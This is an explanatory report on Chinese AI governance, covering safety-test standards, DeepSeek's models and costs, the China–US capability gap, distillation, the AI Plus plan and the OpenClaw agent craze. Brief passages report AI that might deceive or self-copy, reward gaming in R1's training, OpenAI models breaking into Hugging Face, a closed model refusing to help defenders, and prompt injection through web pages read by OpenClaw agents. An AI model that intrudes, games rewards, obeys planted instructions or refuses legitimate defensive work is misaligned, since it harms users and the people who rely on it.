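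Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the developer samples it and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer checks again after collection. Reviewers then examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96% must pass. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the items checked must pass.

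Testers then check the model's answers. The developer has a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for an automated check. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The developer also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of the permitted ones. Because the permitted questions cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

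The standard sets the following minimum numbers of questions for the main test.

| Group of risks | Risks | Questions per risk | Minimum total | Covered by refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | No |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | No |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 | No |

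The core-values group consists mainly of political risks, such as subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. Physical harm comes up in only a few places. One of the seven risks to other people's rights is endangering someone's physical or mental health. The two risks for sensitive services are false or useless answers in fields such as medicine, counselling and automatic control. Together these three risks require just 60 questions.

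This imbalance matters more because the standard sets a single pass mark for all 31 risks combined. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only the required 60 on health and sensitive services, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 30 of them. A chatbot could get all 30 wrong, lose only three percentage points, and still score well above 90% if its other answers were acceptable. If it failed every question on core values, it would lose at least 20 points and fail.

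The cybersecurity provisions mostly protect the model itself. Developers must audit their code, look for hidden backdoors and watch for attempts to manipulate the model or steal data. The 31 risks do not specifically include helping a user break into someone else's computer. In 2024 TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these. The draft national standard three months later omitted that passage, as Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, and the final list of risks does not restore it. Testing for such dangers remains voluntary. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude that the current rules mainly address harmful content and security problems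 and do little to prevent catastrophes.

The tests may also miss faults in the areas they do cover. Bit Wise notes that testers need only ask a question and judge the answer. They don't have to rephrase the question or try to trick the model, as a determined user would. Developers usually run the tests themselves, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that a company could hide forbidden training data from regulators. CSET, which translated the final standard, doubts that the standard's stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

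In practice, officials can be stricter than the written standard. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, found that provincial offices often expect higher scores. It advised clients in 2024 to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Officials also run their own tests and keep the details secret. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that these tests focus on content.

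### What the filings show about delay

There were 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and the total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies whose apps only call an already filed model can use a simpler procedure, registration with a local office, and 955 apps had been registered this way.

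| Two months of 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

The figures for the earlier months come from two Yicai reports, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC now accepts about 66 filings a month, compared with 20 a month in 2024, so the procedure has not stopped companies from launching products. It may still delay them, but measuring the delay would require data on when companies applied and how many gave up, and the CAC publishes only successful filings.

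Two estimates, neither of them solid, suggest that a company that trains its own model waits months to complete filing. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed filing and about 168 had not. Academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to launch them. If none of those 60 had completed filing and the other 108 unfiled models were all waiting, the CAC would have needed more than five months to clear the queue at its 2024 pace. A commercial guide from Tech Jacks Solutions gives three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration.

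The CAC seems to have regarded the workload as a problem. One lawyer said in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and might reserve the thorough procedure for riskier models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. The delay gives companies a reason to sell to businesses or launch abroad first, since the Chinese filing rules may not apply in either case. Officials spend much of the several-month wait checking sensitive content rather than testing for accidents.

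### Does control follow confidence?

The softening of the 2023 draft is a central example of the cycle of loosening and tightening that Singer and Sheehan describe. They tie the cycle to both the state of the economy and confidence in Chinese technology, and they divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How China saw its AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
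| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind in language models | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Back at the frontier | Weak | Wider adoption, with some new controls |

The argument fits the two middle periods best. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and completed the rules on recommendation algorithms while the economy was booming and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. In 2023, with the economy in trouble and ChatGPT far ahead of Chinese chatbots, regulators made concessions to scholars and companies.

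The first period fits only half of the argument. Policy was loose and China felt behind in AI, but its economy was growing steadily. That suggests technological confidence matters more than growth. The period also conflicts with Singer and Sheehan's claim that the two factors first diverged in 2025.

Another difficulty is that a regulation can take years to write. The Party became concerned about recommendation algorithms in 2017 and about deepfakes in 2018 and 2019, when on this account China still felt behind. Regulators completed the deep synthesis rules in late 2022, when the economy was already weak. The strict draft on generative AI came out in April 2023, five months after the shock of ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan attribute the draft's strictness to the CAC following its established approach. If so, the cycle may explain how the leadership settles disputes between agencies better than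 it explains what the CAC wants at a given time.

They also offer a different reason for the easing. Regulators may have decided that chatbots threaten the Party less than social media does, because a chatbot's forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches one user, while a viral post can reach millions. If so, improvements in Chinese models alone would be no reason to expect regulators to tighten the rules again.

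Since Singer and Sheehan published their paper in July 2025, China has both promoted AI adoption and added controls. The State Council set its AI Plus adoption targets in August. In September, rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, and TC260 updated its safety framework. TC260 also issued guidelines for AI emergencies that month, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the country's first attempt at a structured emergency plan for generative AI. In October, China added provisions on AI risk monitoring to its Cybersecurity Law. The same month, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), encouraging government offices to use AI while warning them against adopting models carelessly.

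Singer and Sheehan had expected policy in this period to be hard to predict, because strong technology and a weak economy pull it in opposite directions. That is reasonable, but it means that neither a tightening nor a loosening would count against their theory. Promotion and control have so far grown together, though not equally. The labelling rules and the Cybersecurity Law are binding, but the emergency guidelines and the safety framework are only guidance. Local governments, meanwhile, have funded the adoption drive.

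## DeepSeek and the pace of Chinese model development

Much of the confidence in Chinese AI that Singer and Sheehan date to early 2025 was due to DeepSeek, a small company that did not exist when the government picked its first national champions. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with profits from his fund, High-Flyer. Chinese developers were then still reacting to ChatGPT. Their longest lag behind American models since 2023 was 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

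On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. On 20 January 2025 it followed with R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download, run and alter both models. A week after R1 came out, the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors doubted that AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

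### How DeepSeek saved computing power

V3 contains 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. It uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it needs roughly one-eighteenth of the computation that using all of them would require. Most of its layers hold many small networks called experts. For each token, the model scores how well each expert suits it, then runs the few with the highest scores plus some shared experts that process every token.

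Such a design fails if a few experts get most of the work. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a remedy in which the software slightly lowers the selection score of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones after each training step. The engineers also used less precise arithmetic, compressed the model's working memory and had chips exchange data while calculating. The last step mattered because DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, which was made for China under American export rules and passes data to other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere.

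R1's main innovation was how it learned to reason. Developers had usually shown models worked solutions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The training software gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a single correct result or programming tasks with a set of tests to pass. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the software rewarded an answer for being correct and for following a set format.

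The software then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ spread of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's method doesn't need the second model, often about as large as the first, that an older method uses to estimate how well an answer is going.

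R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its output mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

### What the training costs include

News coverage in 2025 often said DeepSeek's success cost about $6 million. The company published this figure, which assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800 chip.

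| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek warned that the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 figure omits preparatory experiments with a smaller model on other chips. Both figures cover only chip time at an assumed rental price, so they also exclude salaries, the purchase of a cluster and the cost of serving users. V3's final training also used the outputs of an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for that stage seem far too few to include training that model.

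Within these limits, the number is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict V3's training time from its size and data. The prediction was about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. DeepSeek therefore used about as much computing power as would be expected for such a model. American developers could also train models cheaply. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

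### The models of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them, or 3%. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3. With a context of a million tokens, the model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory of its predecessor, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

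Three months later, on 16 July, Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a web page building test on the comparison site Arena, where K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

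In September DeepSeek responded with V4.1-Flash, a model of 552 billion parameters that also interprets images. The company says that it beat K3 and GLM-5.3, the latest model from the Beijing developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on several tests of coding and computer use. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that it also beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some of them. An update five weeks later gave shorter answers and finished tasks faster, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). At the end of October DeepSeek released a new architecture for agents. Meanwhile, Apple chose Alibaba's Qwen models for its AI features, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026).

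### How many months behind?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Every model that topped the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 vary much more, even for the same model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) also calculated that the tests DeepSeek chose would imply a gap of only two months. DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models from any country four months behind the best closed ones. Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, according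 to Caixin Global (2026).

The choice of tests explains much of this. On one set of public mathematics problems, V4 scored 97%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Public tests can overstate a model's ability if similar questions were in its training data, and they can't separate strong models that all score close to 100%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate harder to dismiss as American bias. But the estimate also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It counted five fields equally, so a single hacking test, on which V4 did badly, had as much influence as three mathematics tests on which it did well.

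Analysts also define the gap differently. Models improve in steps, so a new Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can measure the gap from the American model just stronger than the Chinese one, from the one just weaker, or between two smooth trend lines.

In Epoch's figures for 2025, the gap also depends on the date. When Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 25 July, it scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored slightly less in March and OpenAI's o3 slightly more in April, so Alibaba was three to four months behind. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December, scored 144.6, between the same two American models, and so was about eight months behind. The gap had doubled because Chinese scores did not rise for four months, while Google reached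 154.0. The scores are also uncertain by about three points either way, which is nearly three months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI says the frontier has risen since September 2024.

Together, these estimates support a lag of between four and eight months for most of 2025 and early 2026, but they don't show it steadily shrinking.

### Release intervals and computing power

DeepSeek releases models much more often than it makes real advances. Its online documentation (DeepSeek, 2025) lists 16 new or updated models between September 2024 and October 2026, about one every seven weeks, but 16 months passed between V3 and the preview of V4. American companies release models at a similar pace. Between August and December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek released four updates.

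R1 came out 25 days after V3, but DeepSeek had developed the two together, so the interval between releases does not measure the time available for safety tests.

China is much further behind in computing power, the third measure of pace. Epoch estimates the number of calculations used to train each model, and some of its estimates for closed models are little more than informed guesses.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training calculations (trillion trillion) | Reliability of estimate | Capability index |
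|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145 |

R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the computation, and Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying active parameters by training tokens and by six. For V4's main training, this gives about 9.7 trillion trillion calculations, three times as many as for V3 and under half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

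Training methods improve every year, so a company that reaches a given level of capability later can usually reach it with less computation. A country with one-sixteenth of another's computing power can therefore be only months behind in capability. But computing power also limits how many users a company can serve and how many experiments it can run to find better methods.

### Why Chinese developers have kept up

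Liang's fund, rather than the state, paid for R1, but state money may matter more for what follows. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written by experts who visited Shanghai's World AI Conference that July, describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned, without a conventional business model and valued partly on the expectation that the state will support it. Private investors are still keen too. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reports that by early November the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in its second funding round, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

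Competition has probably done more than direct state support to speed up Chinese model development. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1, but saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier. Any company that paused would have lost users to the others. Far fewer models were shown in Shanghai in 2026 than the hundred or more shown the year before, so that pressure may ease.

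DeepSeek's researchers were also very good. They had invented the group comparison behind R1, and they were quick to see where the field was going. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its own preview ten weeks later. A company that already knows an approach works can avoid the expense of trying many that don't.

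Open weights let companies build on each other's work. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Developers also have commercial reasons to give models away. Chinese customers pay little for chatbots, so growth depends on foreign users, who can try an open model without trusting a Chinese server. If they run it on their own chips, the developer needs fewer chips itself. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice.

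The Party has since made openness part of national strategy, and Xi Jinping put it at the centre of a speech at the Shanghai conference. This looks more like an endorsement of an approach that was already succeeding than the original cause of it.

American chip controls have slowed Chinese developers but also forced them to learn to do more with less computing power. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that Chinese companies still trained most frontier models on recent Nvidia chips, which they used through partners abroad. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, though this took up engineers' time. Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system, which helps with training but is less efficient for serving users. Supporters of the controls see these difficulties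 as proof that the controls work. Critics answer that Chinese companies will keep what they have learned even if the US later changes its rules. Graylin thinks the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", which is consistent with China's lag persisting without growing much.

### Distillation

The most disputed cause is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common, and DeepSeek uses it openly on its own models. To build V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The dispute is over distilling American models without permission.

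On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

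In the R1 paper, DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models, although some of the pages contained many answers from those models. This denial covers only the first training stage of one 2024 model and does not address accusations about later ones.

Distillation also cannot easily explain R1-Zero's progress, because that model learned from whether its answers were correct rather than from another model's outputs. The evidence is less clear for the models of 2026. A company that copies its rivals' outputs will tend to stay a few months behind them, but so will a company that is short of chips. Researchers could try to distinguish the two causes by checking whether Chinese progress slows when American companies block suspicious accounts or delay their own releases.

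### Human-level AI and the draft export controls

DeepSeek wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It intends to keep its weights open and is adding images and other media because it believes AGI will require them. In the Chinese laboratories that Graylin and colleagues describe, AGI means a system "smart enough to do human work", and it is one long-term goal among several. This idea of AGI is more modest than the superintelligence that some American companies talk about, though a system that could do all human work would still be extremely powerful.

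In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that China's government was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable of these models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would require companies to get official approval before deploying certain advanced models abroad. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website or an app, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne explained in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

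Under the draft controls, new open releases would receive automatic approval, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, who therefore consider the alarmed reaction overblown. Some specialists they trust think the ministry mainly wants to stop foreign companies from buying start-ups such as the agent developer Manus, whose sale to Meta was blocked by China in April. Others worry that the ministry could later use the same system to restrict open models. As drafted, the controls would do little to slow DeepSeek. In the United States, an order from the Department of Homeland Security restricts DeepSeek's models in civilian government procurement.

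### Does following the leader save safety work or skip it?

A company that is six months behind its American competitors has some safety advantages. It can read about failures in their models before its own become equally capable, and can use published tests and training methods. DeepSeek used a well-known published technique to train R1 for safety. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, used them to train a second model to judge R1's answers, and rewarded R1 accordingly. It then rated R1's safety as "moderate", about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024.

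The methods DeepSeek borrowed have limits, however. R1's last round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek applied the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the final 400 because longer training with them risked teaching the model to earn higher rewards without improving. R1's safety rating also rose well above "moderate" only when DeepSeek added a separate risk control system, and people who download the weights can run R1 without it. DeepSeek acknowledged that users could also remove the model's built-in protections with further training, and that better reasoning made any dangerous instructions from the model more practical to follow.

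There is some evidence that Chinese developers skip safety work as well. Most of the laboratories in Graylin's account treat safety as compliance with government rules, which mainly concern content, and few prioritize loss of control. Several people told Graylin that a shortage of chips leads companies to test less thoroughly, but they also want Washington to relax its chip controls, so the argument suits them. Still, a company with few chips could plausibly use them for training and paying customers first. Triolo is more hopeful and describes a growing group of Chinese institutes that test frontier models, though the institutes appear to have no power to demand access before release.

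Whether a developer reuses safety work or skips it matters more when a model's weights are open. If an American company finds a fault in a model that runs only on its servers, it can change or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a closed American model refused to help with the defence, and the defenders used GLM-5.2 instead.

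Following other AI developers is safest when they have already found a danger and published a remedy early enough for the follower to apply it. A shorter lag leaves less time for this. A follower that develops its own training methods, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, may also create problems that no American company has yet had to solve.

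## The AI Plus plan and the rapid adoption of OpenClaw agents

In August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, the State Council published its opinions on AI Plus, a plan to spread AI throughout the economy. The NDRC, which drafted the opinions, wanted AI to raise productivity. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* describes the aim as sustaining economic growth while the workforce shrinks. Half a year later, Chinese users rushed to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a person's computer. Few other products have spread so fast under the new policy, and security officials warned about it from the start.

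### Six areas and little on safety

*Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), available in a full English translation from CSET, covers six areas that together include almost everything a government deals with.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Models for scientific research, a faster route from laboratory to product, new methods in philosophy |
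| Industry | Factory automation, crop breeding, farm robots, legal and financial services |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, companion apps |
| Livelihoods | Virtual teachers, help with diagnosis, elder care, job training |
| Governance | Government services, public tenders, policing, disaster warning |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for poorer countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

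The opinions say that China should have "fully entered" an intelligent economy and smart society by 2035, but they set no numerical target for that goal. They also don't mention human-level AI. Gong Ke, a Chinese AI expert quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* (2026), took this as a sign that the government puts diffusion first. Gong also said that the opinions contain nothing about chips, but one section backs "breakthrough innovation in AI chips".

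The last of the 14 numbered sections covers safety. In it, the State Council asked officials to prevent risks from opaque models, hallucinations (confident false answers) and algorithmic bias. It also called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with stricter management for riskier uses. As in the 2017 plan, it set numerical targets for adoption but not for safety. Elsewhere the State Council called for better "fault tolerance" in managing trials of AI, so that officials who back a failed experiment have less to fear. This may be sensible for a pilot project in a warehouse, but the State Council did not specify in the opinions which faults are too dangerous to tolerate.

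### What would 90% measure?

The targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 cover "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" together. The State Council did not say whether it meant a share of people, companies or devices. Because it counts AI phones, cars and wearables as smart devices, China could move towards 90% as people replace their old phones, even if few of them use agents.

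Specialists disagree about what the figure means. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, takes it to mean AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether it referred to the six areas or the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text was unclear. Sheehan calls the targets "borderline impossible" to hit and impossible to measure. But if nobody can measure a target, officials can always declare that they have met it, which weakens the criticism that the targets are too hard to hit.

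### How officials and state companies respond

AI Plus signals to officials in the same way as the 2017 plan, a method Sheehan calls "call-and-response". Within weeks, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued a plan for energy. Its goal for 2027, in CSET's translation, is a "preliminary innovation system" combining energy and AI, which is as hard to check as the national target. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, also translated by CSET, similarly aims for smart education in schools with global influence "among the best in the world".

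State companies are the easiest for the Party to mobilise, but Sheehan doubts they have the skills to use AI well. Many state companies and local governments hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Sheehan cites a review from a few months later that found the adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow". A state company can therefore report that it has adopted AI while its staff hardly use it. That would make the official figures look better without exposing many people to new risks.

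### Forecasts for AI Plus

Both Singer and Sheehan expected the plan to fall short, mainly for lack of money. Local governments had lost much of their income from land sales, and public revenue had dropped from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investors had also pulled back. By Sheehan's figures, Chinese AI companies raised about $25 billion in 2021 and $8.6 billion in 2024. Singer reported a further fall of nearly 50% in early 2025, while Sheehan's figures for 2025 were roughly level with 2024.

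Integrating AI was the other difficulty. A restaurant could join a delivery app in the 2010s with little effort, but a hospital may need years to fit AI to its records, procedures and legal duties. Singer thought few investors would wait that long.

Sheehan also set out an optimistic case. The richest cities still had money and could show others what worked. China's factories and hardware suppliers gave developers many places to test AI in industry. The plan gave officials political cover to experiment, and might encourage judges to let companies train models on copyrighted work. Sheehan still leaned towards pessimism, and thought that if AI spread widely, economic recovery, cheaper technology and persistent entrepreneurs would deserve more credit than the plan.

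Funding has since been easier to get than the pessimists feared, at least for the strongest companies, as DeepSeek's latest funding round shows. Daily token use has also risen sharply. Neither fact shows that hospitals or factories have integrated AI deeply, so the argument about integration still holds. But OpenClaw could spread without that integration because individuals could install it themselves.

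### Worry about jobs

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer describes a different danger, that AI Plus could work too well and destroy jobs faster than the government can respond. Graduates are especially exposed because a field can change completely while they are studying it.

Chinese policy circles have come to share this worry. Sheehan (2026), in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, asked roughly 12 influential AI policy specialists to rank seven risks. Employment came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. The sample is tiny, but several specialists separately told Sheehan that a 2024 dispute in Wuhan had changed official thinking. A taxi company there accused technology companies of using robotaxis to snatch drivers' "rice bowls", and the complaint spread widely online.

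The State Council's AI Plus opinions include one sentence on employment risks. CSET translates it as an instruction to use AI to assess those risks, whereas Sheehan reads it as an instruction to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment. Sheehan's reading fits what followed. A standards group soon wrote voluntary guidance on assessing how generative AI affects jobs, and in January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment. Beijing's labour bureau also publicised a case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI could do the job. Such rulings may slow layoffs, but they don't help graduates who have never been hired.

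Anxiety about work also encouraged people to adopt AI. Poe Zhao, a technology writer whom Sheehan quotes, described enthusiasm for OpenClaw as closer to "grassroots career panic" than to ordinary interest in a new tool.

### What OpenClaw does

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw as free, open-source software in November 2025. It connects an AI model of the user's choice, such as one of DeepSeek's, to the user's files, email, calendar and other programs. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes three main parts: instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a memory of earlier work.

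A shop owner might ask OpenClaw to answer routine emails every morning. The model selects a first step, such as opening the inbox, and OpenClaw carries it out. The model then uses the result to select the next step, until it marks the job as finished. If the model misinterprets a customer's complaint, OpenClaw can send a bad reply or delete the complaint before the owner has seen either, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad draft.

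OpenClaw spread quickly in China partly because Chinese models made it cheap to run. The founder of 53AI, a Chinese technology company, said that two tasks cost about 1 yuan ($0.14) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one, according to Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu offered simple installation through their cloud services, which increased demand for their computing power. Users called running OpenClaw "raising a lobster", after its red logo. Some had little technical experience, such as a 60-year-old retired electronics worker who hoped to use it to organise his specialist knowledge, according to Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026).

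### Promotion and warnings at the same time

| 2026 | Adoption and support | Warnings and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | | MIIT warns that some OpenClaw installations are easy to attack |
| 6 March | Nearly 1,000 people queue at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for installation | |
| 8 March | Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposes free installation services and subsidies | |
| 10 March | The phone maker Honor launches a platform for agents | The national cybersecurity response team issues an alert |
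| 11 March | Huawei launches its own version | Bloomberg reports warnings to government agencies and state companies |
| 13 March | | A police ministry centre warns of installations open to the internet |
| Mid-March | | The Ministry of State Security publishes a safety manual |
| 21 March | Tencent hosts another installation event in Shenzhen | |
| 22 March | | The response team issues detailed guidelines |

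*Raising Claws* (Xiong, 2026) dates the crowd at Tencent to 6 March, a month after MIIT's first alert. According to Global Times' summary of that alert, MIIT warned that default or careless settings left some installations highly vulnerable to attacks and leaks. Tencent's engineers nonetheless set up the software on laptops that students, retirees and office workers had brought.

Longgang's draft offered subsidies of up to 2 million yuan and "Lobster Service Zones" with free installation help, according to The Asset. It also offered up to 10 million yuan for one-person companies. Gordon calls this money a grant, but *OpenClaw AI mania in China* describes it as equity financing, which would give the investor a share in the business. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, offered up to 5 million yuan for robotics and industrial breakthroughs that used OpenClaw. The commentator Afra Wang said local officials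 were "racing to be the district that claims credit for nurturing the next wave".

China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. It warned that attackers who found a way in could take over the whole system. Attackers could also hide instructions in a web page, which an agent reading the page would follow as if they came from its owner. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, was more concerned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" became popular, and the topic passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

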